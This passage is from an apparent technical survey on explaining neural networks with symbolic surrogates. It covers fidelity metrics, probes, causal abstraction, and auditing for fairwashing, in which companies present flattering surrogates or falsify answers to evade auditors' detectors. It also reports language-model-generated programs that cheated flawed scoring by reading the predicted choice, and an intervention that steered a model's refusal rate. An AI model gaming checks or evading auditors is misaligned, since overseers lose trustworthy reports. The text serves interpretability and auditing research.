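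Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten scripted agents in a simple grid world, on people acting out the same scripts, and on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. ROTE predicted actions better than a network trained to copy the agents, a language model asked directly for the next action, and a method that infers goals. It predicted people's actions about as accurately as human observers did, doing better on repetitive routines and worse on some others, such as patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. When the scripted agents moved to a new environment, ROTE's programs predicted their actions less accurately than in the original one, but still better than the other methods did.

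ROTE can start from about 20 observed actions, whereas the rock-paper-scissors search used thousands. ROTE's weights show how far the evidence favours one program over another, but if the language model never proposes the right program, a wrong one can still receive nearly all the weight. Because the researchers wrote the grid-world scripts themselves, they could run a stronger test by checking how often ROTE recovers the same rules. Their main results instead measure how well it predicts actions. They mention that future work could ask whether the structure of the programs matches the way people reason about others' minds.

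### Rejecting programs that cheat

An automated search can find programs that score well only because the scoring is flawed. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) found that some generated programs used the choice they were supposed to predict, and others relied on random numbers, which can produce a good score by luck. Their system, DisCo, has two components that guard against bad programs.

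The first, the Validator, applies four checks before a program can compete. The program must always give the same output for the same input. It must not use the choice it is predicting. Its predictions must not change when the researchers scramble later data. It also must not use negative list indices, which in Python count back from the end, because the first prediction could then depend on the last observation.

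The second component, the Cleaner, looks for unnecessary parameters. If two parameters are strongly correlated, or if one parameter hardly varies between people, the Cleaner prompts the language model for a simpler program and keeps it if it fits about as well.

DisCo modelled people in three experiments, on planning, learning and memory. Its scores combine fit with a penalty for each parameter, and lower is better. In the planning experiment, the experts' models scored 255 and 258, and DisCo averaged 221. When the researchers started from the simpler expert model and switched off both components, the average fell to 158, with large differences between runs. Although this score was better, 17.8% of the programs that the search accepted gave inconsistent outputs and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. When the researchers started from the other expert model, removing both components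 made little difference to the score. All five DisCo runs in each experiment ended with a valid program, compared with three of five for GeCCo, an earlier system of this kind. GeCCo lets the language model change the code that calculates the likelihood, and some of its final programs had choice probabilities that didn't add up to one.

In the rock-paper-scissors study, programs cannot look up the move they are predicting, because they receive only the rounds already played and separate code scores their predictions. The ARC method has less protection against cheating, because the language model is given the wrong answer before it writes a program to produce it. The limit on changed lines makes it harder to hard-code that answer. The examples in the puzzle also provide an independent check, but most of the programs written to reproduce people's mistakes fail it.

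Wang and colleagues reward short code but do not check for redundant parameters. In their program for people, the values of a win, a loss and a tie are adjustable, as is the consistency parameter β. Doubling the three values while halving β would leave many of the predictions nearly unchanged, much as λ and β could replace each other in prospect theory. They could not simply add the Cleaner to their method, because it compares parameter values across many people, and a single language model provides only one set. Researchers could instead refit the program to different samples of the model's games and look for parameters that always change together.

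## Measuring how well the surrogate matches the network

The drone trees matched their networks' actions 97.9% of the time, and the polite-speech equation had a mean squared error of 0.03. Both numbers are hard to interpret without the score of a surrogate that has learned nothing, tested on the same inputs. The choice of inputs can matter just as much.

### Four measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer. It applies whenever the outputs are actions or labels, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose the delivery robot's network faces 1,000 situations, going in 950 and stopping in 50. The rule "always go" agrees with it 95% of the time. The rule "stop if a pedestrian is near" gives these results:

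| | Network stops | Network goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts "stop" | 40 | 30 |
| Rule predicts "go" | 10 | 920 |

The pedestrian rule agrees in 960 situations, or 96%, which is only one point better than a rule that never predicts a stop.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Let p_o be the observed agreement, and p_e the agreement to expect if the surrogate gave each answer as often as it does now but at random. Then

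κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For "always go", p_e = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ = 0. For the pedestrian rule, p_e = 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.887, so κ = 0.073 / 0.113, or about 0.65.

Kappa also gives a better idea of how strong the evidence is. The two rules give different answers in 70 situations, of which the pedestrian rule gets 40 right and "always go" gets 30. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time, so the one-point lead in accuracy could be luck. But the pedestrian rule correctly predicts 40 of the network's 50 stops, while a rule that predicted 70 stops at random would get only three or four right on average.

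A single score still doesn't show where the errors are. *REASONX*, a tool for querying decision trees (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), uses the fidelity at each leaf. The pedestrian rule is a tree with two leaves. When it predicts "go", the network goes 99% of the time (920 of 930), but when it predicts "stop", the network stops only 57% of the time (40 of 70). An engineer who wants to know why the robot stops should pay more attention to the 57% than to the overall 96%.

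When the outputs are numbers, such as prices or steering angles, the usual measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the network's average output scores 0. Kappa has the same structure, since it equals 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e). Both measures divide the surrogate's disagreement with the network by a simple baseline's, then subtract the result from 1. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) generalises this by letting the researcher choose any baseline for the denominator. The baseline should be a serious alternative to the surrogate, unlike the random parameter values used in the polite-speech study.

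If the network chooses its actions partly at random, a surrogate should predict probabilities. The normalised likelihood, which Wang and colleagues used for rock-paper-scissors, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the surrogate gave to the network's actions:

exp( (1/n) · Σ_i ln g(a_i | x_i) )

Guessing at random among k options scores 1/k, but the best possible score depends on how random the network is. If the network has a 70% probability of stopping at every choice, a surrogate that predicts 70% scores only 0.54, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The agreement rate has the same problem, because a perfect copy that drew its own random actions would match the network's only 58% of the time. A researcher who can read the network's probabilities can avoid this problem by comparing them directly with the surrogate's.

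### Which inputs to test

A surrogate's score on the inputs used to fit it is too optimistic, because a large enough tree can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold some inputs back for testing. With an agent, they should hold back whole runs, because consecutive images from a robot are almost identical and a random split would put near-copies of the test images into the fitting data.

A held-out test averages over inputs, so good results on common inputs can hide poor ones on rare inputs. Burger trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 places where it gave the two classes nearly equal probability. Around each place, he fitted a local surrogate to 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over all the test points, but 0.109 over those closest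 to the place the surrogate was supposed to explain. The surrogate's score relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 over all the points and 0.26 over the closest ones. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the average.

A surrogate may also fail under distribution shift, when people use it on inputs that differ from those researchers tested it on. For example, a surrogate tested in summer might not match the network in snow. Researchers can look for such failures by testing on unusual inputs, including staged combinations that break normal correlations, such as an umbrella on a dry day.

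If the claim is about real situations, these inputs still have to be possible. Burger added random noise to five features of census records, a common way to generate test cases, and about 73% of the results were impossible. Most had a negative capital gain or loss, although the census data only allows values of zero or more for both. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Agreement on such records may be useful for studying how a network handles impossible inputs, but it is poor evidence of how the network treats real people.

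### Letting the surrogate act

In a test on recorded behaviour, the surrogate's mistakes don't affect later test situations. If the pedestrian rule wrongly predicts "go", the next situation is still the one that followed the network's stop. In a closed-loop test, the surrogate controls the robot, so its mistakes change the situations it faces later and can compound.

Researchers can compare the reward that the surrogate and the network earn, the routes they take, and the actions they would choose in the states that the surrogate reaches. Reward is the easiest to measure but is the weakest evidence that the surrogate describes the network, as the VIPER trees showed. The best test depends on what the surrogate has to predict. Agreement on recorded states is enough for predicting the robot's next action in a known situation, but predicting where it will be in ten minutes requires a closed-loop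 test, because small differences accumulate. A rule that agrees with the network 96% of the time would match it at 20 crossings in a row only 44% of the time, if the rule's errors were independent.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found a wide gap between surrogates' agreement with the network and the reward they earned in two Atari games. They fitted trees and formulas to the network's chosen actions in situations on the boundary between two actions, using only 36 situations in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner. One formula played badly even though it agreed with its Ms. Pac-Man network in 82.9% of states, while a tree that agreed with its Road Runner network in only 54.7% of states scored slightly higher than the network.

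So high fidelity and a good score in the game do not imply each other. The formula may have predicted the network's routine moves correctly but missed the few that decide the game. Low fidelity can still matter in an explanation, since anyone who used the Road Runner tree to predict the network's next action would be wrong almost half the time, however well the tree plays. The two figures also aren't evidence of a trade-off between fidelity and performance, because they come from different games, networks and kinds of surrogate.

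Both figures are hard to interpret. If several of Road Runner's 18 actions often have the same effect, 54.7% understates how similarly the tree and the network behave. The 82.9% figure would be little better than always predicting the same action if the network chose that action 80% of the time. This is plausible, since some recordings in the ReShap study contained only one action. The surrogates also test 16 unnamed numbers computed from the screen, with conditions such as "feature 12 is at most 14,173". Even perfect agreement with the network would not make these conditions readable, as Qian and Zhao acknowledge.

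### Matching the network without matching the world

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, raises a different complaint about fidelity, that a surrogate can match a network closely but predict the real outcomes much less accurately. He trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions, which it matched with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the actual costs did better than the surrogate, with an R² of 0.78.

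Eshbaugh concludes that a surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes it accurate. The surrogate mostly reproduced the network's predictions, as intended, but it missed non-linear effects, such as two risks that together cost more than the sum of their separate effects. A customer can therefore use a linear surrogate to estimate the cost the network will predict, but not to understand why the network is more accurate than a linear formula.

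The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is also suspiciously large. The best linear copy of a network can predict worse than the best linear model of the data only if the network's errors follow a linear pattern. If both formulas were least-squares fits and Eshbaugh scored everything on the same records, a linear correction would add the missing 0.11 to the network's R², raising it from 0.87 to 0.98. Such an easy improvement seems unlikely, so part of the drop may come from how he fitted or tested the models. Either way, matching the network is still different from matching the data.

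Another of his experiments seems to show a real failure of fidelity. He trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it and its linear surrogate on the richest and poorest 10%. The surrogate's fidelity, measured by R², was about 0.65 in the middle range but only 0.29 for the poorest 10%. Some of this drop may be due to the formula for R², which gives a lower score for the same errors when the network's predictions vary less.

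At the top of the range, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93 and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. Fidelity is calculated without the true prices, so it did not show that the network had become unreliable. Deciding whether to trust the network requires measuring its accuracy separately.

### Testing the method on known answers

A high score doesn't show that the fitting method has found the right rule, and a low one doesn't show whether the method or the surrogate's form is to blame. Recovery tests help with both problems by using artificial agents whose rules the researcher already knows. For parameters, the procedure is:

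1. Write an agent with a known value, such as a robot that stops when a pedestrian is within 5 metres.
2. Give it the same test situations as the network, with a similar amount of randomness in its answers.
3. Fit the surrogate to those answers alone.
4. Compare the estimate with the true value, and repeat the test with many other values.

Suppose the test scenes contain pedestrians only at 2, 4, 8 and 12 metres. Any threshold from 4 metres up to just under 8 reproduces the artificial robot's answers, so the program might return 7.9 instead of 5. Before drawing any conclusion about the network, the engineer then knows that the experiment needs scenes with pedestrians between 4 and 8 metres away.

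To test how well they can choose between models, researchers simulate agents of each kind, fit every candidate model to every agent, and count how often each model fits best. One candidate might describe a robot that stops based on the pedestrian's distance, and another a robot that stops based on the time until a collision. If everything in the test scenes moves at the same speed, the two rules can give identical answers, and then no fitting method can tell them apart.

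Suppose that, with varied speeds, the distance model wins for 90% of the distance robots but also for 30% of the collision-time robots, perhaps because the score favours simpler models. If the two kinds of robot were equally likely beforehand, the distance model is right in 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, of the cases where it wins. The planted-error test on the ARC puzzles used the same idea.

Recovery tests show only that a method can find the correct model when it is among the candidates. The target network may follow a rule nobody has thought of. Training a flexible network to predict the target's behaviour from the same information as the surrogate gives some idea of how much the candidates miss. If guessing scores 0.33, the surrogate 0.48 and the flexible network 0.50, the surrogate has captured most of the pattern the flexible network found. If the flexible network scores 0.70 instead,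 the surrogate has missed something important.

The flexible network's score can help to show why a surrogate predicts poorly, although it is not an upper limit, as the rock-paper-scissors study showed. If the flexible network receives only the surrogate's named concepts, its score shows roughly how well any model could predict from them. If it predicts much better than the surrogate, the surrogate's rules are too simple or badly fitted. If both predict poorly, and the target gives consistent answers to repeated inputs, a concept is probably missing, like "pavement wet" in the earlier example.

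### Guarantees and their cost

For some uses of a surrogate, high average agreement with the network is not enough. State and colleagues' tool can answer questions about whole ranges of inputs. In their example, a small tree predicts whether water in a heated room is liquid. If the room is at −10°C, the tool calculates that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. When the tree is a surrogate, that answer is true of the network only if the two agree across the whole range, including at untested values.

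Random sampling provides a limited guarantee. If a surrogate and a network agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source. Estimating an agreement rate to within one percentage point, at the same confidence level, takes about 18,000 inputs by a standard worst-case formula. Testing that many is easy if the network runs in a simulator. But the guarantee no longer holds if the source of the inputs changes, and the few inputs on which the two disagree could include every crossing with a child in the road.

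Exact equivalence would remove both problems. Vidal and Ferry describe a way to get it when shrinking a collection of decision trees. A program finds a smaller collection that matches the original on a list of inputs, then searches for an input on which the two differ. It adds this input to the list and tries again, until it can prove that no difference remains. Comparing two single trees is quick, but the search is harder for collections. Even deciding whether one tree matches a collection is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

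A compromise is to require an exact match only on plausible inputs, such as those that resemble the available data. This allows a smaller surrogate, but somebody has to decide which inputs are plausible, and the guarantee does not cover any that they wrongly exclude.

### Surrogates chosen to look acceptable

Surrogates with equal fidelity can give different explanations, even on the same inputs. Burger fitted local surrogates to a model trained on census data and varied how he drew the sample. Shuffling the features changed which one appeared most important in 20% of cases, while the error hardly changed (from 0.0064 to 0.0066). Drawing a new sample in the same way changed the top feature in 8% of cases. A company that has to explain its decisions could exploit this by trying many surrogates and publishing the most flattering one.

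Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how. They imagine a group of people who sue over a model's decisions and demand an explanation. Unfairness here means the gap between the rates at which two groups, such as men and women, receive the favourable decision. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

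A higher β produces a fairer-looking list. For a random forest that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and has an unfairness of 0.13, LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people but had an unfairness of only 0.058. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the rule list. On criminal records, halving the unfairness reduced agreement more, and the best list agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time.

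A surrogate can have high fidelity and still give a misleading account of the network. Suppose a network approves 200 of 500 men and 135 of 500 women for a loan, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate that copies all these decisions except for approving 65 more women shows no gap, yet it agrees with the network on 93.5% of applicants. All 65 errors involve women whom the network rejected, the people with the most reason to complain.

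A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), covered four datasets and several kinds of model, including neural networks. Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness agreed with it on more than 81% of people in the criminal records dataset and more than 90% in the other three. Fidelity was similar for people whose data had not been used to fit the surrogate. It also often stayed high when the surrogate was compared with a different model. One surrogate agreed with a neural network 95% of the time and with three other models 93% to 95% of the time. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a drop in fidelity to expose the deception.

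Some of these agreement rates may be less impressive than they look. If the network rejects 90% of applicants, a rule that rejects everybody has 90% fidelity and treats both groups alike. Its kappa would be 0, so asking for kappa would at least rule out the crudest fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If the range runs from almost none to a great deal, no single one of these surrogates is good evidence that the network is fair.

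*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a detector that compares the surrogate's errors in the two groups. In the loan example, the surrogate makes no errors about men but approves 18% of the women whom the network rejected (65 of 365). This imbalance suggests that somebody adjusted the surrogate.

An honest surrogate can also understate unfairness. Suppose that in both groups it approves a share T of the people the network approved and a share F of those it rejected. If the network approves a share p of a group, the surrogate approves F + (T − F)·p, so

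surrogate's gap = (T − F) × network's gap

With T = 0.90 and F = 0.05, a gap of 13 points shrinks to 11 without any intention to deceive. The detector therefore needs a threshold for flagging surrogates, and the result depends heavily on where the auditor sets it. For one model of the criminal records with a gap of 0.214, a company that knew about the detector could present a surrogate with no gap if the threshold was 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 0.107. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the detector as robust to informed companies, but this is true only at low thresholds, which are also more likely to flag honest surrogates.

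The detector requires the network's actual decisions about the people who complained. An auditor who has those decisions and knows each person's group can calculate the gap between groups in the network's decisions without a surrogate. This shows whether the decisions were unequal, but not whether the company meant to deceive.

The company may also falsify the answers it gives the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that changing two answers out of 400 can hide an excess gap of one percentage point. If the auditor independently knows the right answers to 20 of the 400, the chance of catching at least one of the changes is only about 10%. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking the company's answers against a second source that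 the company does not control, even if that source is imperfect.

Another approach is to stop the company from choosing which surrogate to present. *ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography to let a company prove, without revealing its model, that it computed an explanation with an agreed method and on the same model it uses for everyone. If the agreement also fixes the method's settings and random choices, the company can no longer search for a flattering surrogate. The agreed method may still be inaccurate, so the auditor still has to measure the fidelity of its explanations.

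## Whether the categories exist inside the network

Even perfect fidelity supports only the behaviour claim. Take two programs that add three numbers, a, b and c:

- Program 1 computes s = a + b and outputs s + c.
- Program 2 computes t = b + c and outputs a + t.

Program 1 and Program 2 give the same output for every input, so no one can tell them apart by querying them. But only Program 1 computes the sum of the first two numbers. A surrogate with the category "sum of the first two" would correctly describe only Program 1, even though it would have the same fidelity to both programs.

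This is underdetermination, where several models fit the same behaviour equally well. It is hard to avoid because, as *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* points out, if one algorithm produces the right outputs, indefinitely many others do too. It arose in the ARC study, where different programs drew the same wrong grid. Kolen's related objection is that the machine an observer extracts can depend on how fine-grained the observations are.

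### An older dispute about mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store what they see as something like a picture or as a set of abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question. (This is John Anderson, who later developed ACT-R.)

Suppose the picture theory has three parts: E turns what a person sees into a picture, T transforms the picture, and D turns the result into a response. Let f be a one-to-one translation from pictures into statements, and f⁻¹ the translation back. A rival theory that stores only statements can then use

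E* = E, then f

T* = f⁻¹, then T, then f

D* = f⁻¹, then D

The translations cancel out, so both theories give the same responses. The rival also takes one step for every step of the original, so it predicts the same reaction times if the corresponding steps take equally long.

Anderson's example is an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright. In the rival theory, it holds a list of the letter's lines and their angles, and changes those angles a little at a time. Both theories predict that people take longer when the letter is further from upright.

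Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, replied that psychologists want more than matching outputs. Two theories are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs by different mechanisms. Strong equivalence also requires the same steps. Pylyshyn thinks psychologists would rightly prefer a theory in which response times follow from the number of operations performed over one that calculates them from an equation. One could therefore ask why a list of statements should change its angle slowly. Anderson answered that slow rotation is just as much an added assumption in the picture theory.

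Pylyshyn also distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to one. Planets conform to the laws of motion without consulting them. One sign that a rule exists as a separate part of a system is that someone can add or delete it individually. A surrogate's rules may describe a network without existing inside it, just as the laws of motion describe a planet.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's conclusion does not follow from his theorem. One fallacy he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The two addition programs violate this assumption. After the first step, Program 1 holds a + b and c, while Program 2 holds a and b + c, and no function converts one pair into the other. The programs keep different information, so someone who could inspect their states could tell them apart.

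### What timing, errors and simplicity can add

Some rival theories predict different response times. In the 1960s, the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. If people check the items one by one and stop at a match, each extra item on the list should add about half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". Sternberg found that each extra item added about the same time to both, which suggests that people check the whole list every time.

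Timing is less useful for neural networks because many perform the same number of operations regardless of the input. A language model that writes out its reasoning may write more for harder problems, but the length of the text is only a rough guide to the computation behind it.

Errors can help distinguish rival programs that fail on different problems. Suppose a faulty memory cannot hold an intermediate result above 9. Program 1 then fails on 6 + 5 + 1 and Program 2 fails on 1 + 5 + 6, because in each case the program's first step gives 11. But if the memory works, there are no errors to compare.

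Simplicity can rule out a program that adds 100 at the start and subtracts it at the end, but Programs 1 and 2 are equally simple. Anderson found that general principles such as simplicity and efficiency can also conflict. A single code for pictures and words would be simpler, but separate codes would be more efficient. He thought such principles might show how many codes people have, but not what the codes are like.

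He did accept that physiological evidence could settle the matter if anyone could observe the brain working on pictures or statements, though he thought this unlikely. Researchers can record every number inside a neural network and change any of them, but interpreting the numbers is the difficult part.

### Probes

To build a probe for "pedestrian near" in the delivery robot's network, the engineer records the activity of one layer on several thousand images, labels each image, and trains a small classifier on most of them. With h for the layer's activity, a linear probe estimates the probability of a pedestrian as

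1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training sets the weights w and the number b. The engineer then tests the probe on the remaining images.

A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting something the network has already computed. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses this as a reason to prefer linear probes. Even a simple probe can score well by memorising, so researchers also train it on a control task with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If a probe scores 95% with the real labels and 90% with the random ones, most of its success could come from memorisation.

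As the first section noted, a network may not use a concept that a probe can read. For example, the robot's early layers might register both pedestrians and the colour of the light, while its later layers use only the light. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activity can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use. The engineer can check by removing the probe's direction from the activity:

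new h = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) · w

The probe's reading w·h is then zero for every image. If the robot's decisions stay the same, the network probably wasn't using that direction, though it might also encode pedestrians elsewhere.

Several recent experiments have found this gap between the information that can be read from a network and the information the network uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained networks on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read two features of the nesting, depth and distance, even on unfamiliar kinds of sequences, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour.

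A probe can also fail on activity that the network uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), networks counted the objects in images. In the middle layers, the activity at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but the activity no longer affected the answer. Each position in the middle layers probably contributes only local information, which the network has not yet added up. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong concept.

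Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested an existing probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model relied on most. Removing these shared features changed the model's answer up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe used, and 1% for random features. So some of the features the probe read drove the model's answers, but most did not.

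The ACT-R study of the StarCraft agent has the same limitation as a probe. It used a memory model and a t-SNE map, but it did not change the network's activity to see whether the agent would act differently.

### Swapping one intermediate result

Removing a concept can show that a network uses it, but a claim about mechanism also needs evidence of how the network uses it. An interchange intervention tests this by replacing one intermediate result with its value from another run. Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and the proposed surrogate is Program 1. The researcher must test whether some group of units in a middle layer carries s, the sum of the first two numbers.

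1. Choose two inputs, a base (2, 3, 4) and a source (6, 1, 5). The correct answers are 9 and 12.
2. Work out what the surrogate predicts. In the source run, s = 6 + 1 = 7. Putting this value into the base run gives 7 + 4 = 11.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activity of the chosen units.
4. Run it on the base, but overwrite those units with the recorded activity, and let the later layers continue as usual.
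5. Compare the output with 11, then repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

The correct answer to neither input is 11, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. Other outputs are informative too:

| Output after the swap | What the units appear to carry |
|---|---|
| 11 | The sum of the first two numbers, as in Program 1 |
| 8 | The sum of the last two numbers, as in Program 2 |
| 12 | Everything that determines the answer |
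| 9 | Nothing that affects the answer |

A single pair can mislead, so researchers test many. For instance, with (2, 3, 4) and (5, 1, 7), both programs predict 10.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory. Let τ be a mapping that translates the network's internal states into values of the surrogate's variables. The surrogate is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention in an agreed set,

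τ(network after the intervention) = surrogate after the corresponding intervention

This makes the mechanism claim testable. The surrogate must match the network both in normal operation and when someone interferes with its intermediate steps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this requirement alone does not specify where each variable is. To locate the variables, researchers use a stricter version, constructive abstraction, which assigns each one its own non-overlapping block of the network.

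Few networks match the surrogate perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the surrogate predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that is right on all four combinations of them but has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. The surrogate has two intermediate variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of input combinations for each, which makes 32 swaps. The network gives the right output in 26 of them.

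Like fidelity, this number needs a baseline. If there are only two possible outputs and they are equally common, guessing gives 50%.

### From units to directions

A variable may be spread over many units that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a method that searches for directions instead of units. It learns a rotation, which describes the same activity along new axes, each a mixture of the original units. The method adjusts the rotation until swapping values along some of these axes has the effect the surrogate predicts. Researchers then test the rotation on new pairs of inputs.

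*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of this method on a large language model. It tested Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on whether an amount of money lay between two limits. The surrogate that matched well had two true-or-false variables, one for whether the amount was above the lower limit and the other for whether it was below the upper limit. If the base amount is inside the range and the source amount is too low, swapping in the source's value for the first variable should change the answer from "yes" to "no". This was stronger evidence than any of the behavioural fits to language models described earlier, but it concerned one simple task and surrogates that the researchers had thought of in advance.

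### When the mapping does the work

The search trains the mapping to make the surrogate succeed, so the mapping may supply what the network lacks. For example, in the addition task, the three raw inputs can be described, before the network has processed them, by the sum of the first two, their difference, and the third number. The base (2, 3, 4) becomes (5, −1, 4) and the source (6, 1, 5) becomes (7, 5, 5). Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives (7, −1, 4), which translates back into the raw inputs (3, 4, 4).

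Any network that adds correctly will now output 11, as Program 1 predicts. The test has therefore found "the sum of the first two" in a layer where the network has not added them. A similar mapping finds b + c in the same layer, so Program 2 also passes. The test can distinguish the two programs only at a later layer. Once a network has merged b and c, as Program 2 does, no mapping of that layer can recover a + b.

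Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result. If the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction, in the sense that researchers usually test, of any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
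- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

This is because a layer that still contains the whole input contains everything needed to run any algorithm. A flexible mapping can run the algorithm itself, compute the answer the algorithm predicts after a swap, and produce activity that makes the network give that answer. The mapping works much like Anderson's f, which also let one theory imitate another by translating between them. The assumption that no layer loses information resembles the one Hayes-Roth attacked.

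Sutter and colleagues then showed that such mappings can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The surrogate chooses the name using one variable, the order in which the names appear. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the surrogate with them. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange accuracy.

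The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex mapping was almost perfect from the start of training, but the accuracy of a linear mapping rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. A smaller network received four short lists of numbers and had to compute (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. Linear mappings did much worse in its third layer than in earlier ones, while complex mappings did well in all of them and so would not have revealed any real difference between the layers.

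### Restricting the mapping

The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings, which leave less room for the mapping itself to do the computation. So far, linear mappings have been enough for many purposes. In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form. However, researchers have found clearly non-linear storage in smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

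So a linear mapping can miss a variable that is there or find one that isn't, as it did in the addition example. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports both problems. Pure rotations failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible mapping. But a more flexible linear mapping could link unrelated features so that they imitated the variable the researchers were looking for. In one case, it made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

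*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a further limit by using linear mappings that cannot amplify the activity they translate, so they cannot turn a faint trace into a strong signal. But any such limit assumes something about how networks store information, which is part of what researchers want to discover. Sutter and colleagues concede that they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear mappings, and suggest deciding case by case.

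Tests on new inputs are a more promising safeguard. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, and interchange accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a variable that the model used for names in general. Their ordinary tests, which used new sentences but names from the training set, had not exposed this.

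Researchers should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and test rival surrogates at the same location. In the addition example, both programs pass at the raw inputs, so the test can't distinguish them there. If one passes and the other fails in a middle layer, under the same restrictions on the mapping, that is much better evidence for the one that passes, though only relative to the other surrogates tested.

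### NeuroCogMap: from a network's interior to a model of people

Researchers can also use a network's internal structure to suggest new symbolic models. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, did this with the small language model Gemma2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from its activity and grouped features that responded to similar texts into 270 "parcels". Another language model described each parcel's function, such as fact-checking or contradiction analysis.

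Some of the evidence for the parcels comes from interventions. In Gemma2-2B, the researchers strengthened parcels that were more active when the model refused harmful requests and suppressed those that were more active when it failed to refuse. The model's refusal rate on one test rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. This shows that the parcels affect refusal, but it is weaker evidence that their names are accurate, because a model that refused every request would score 100% on such a test, whatever the parcels represented.

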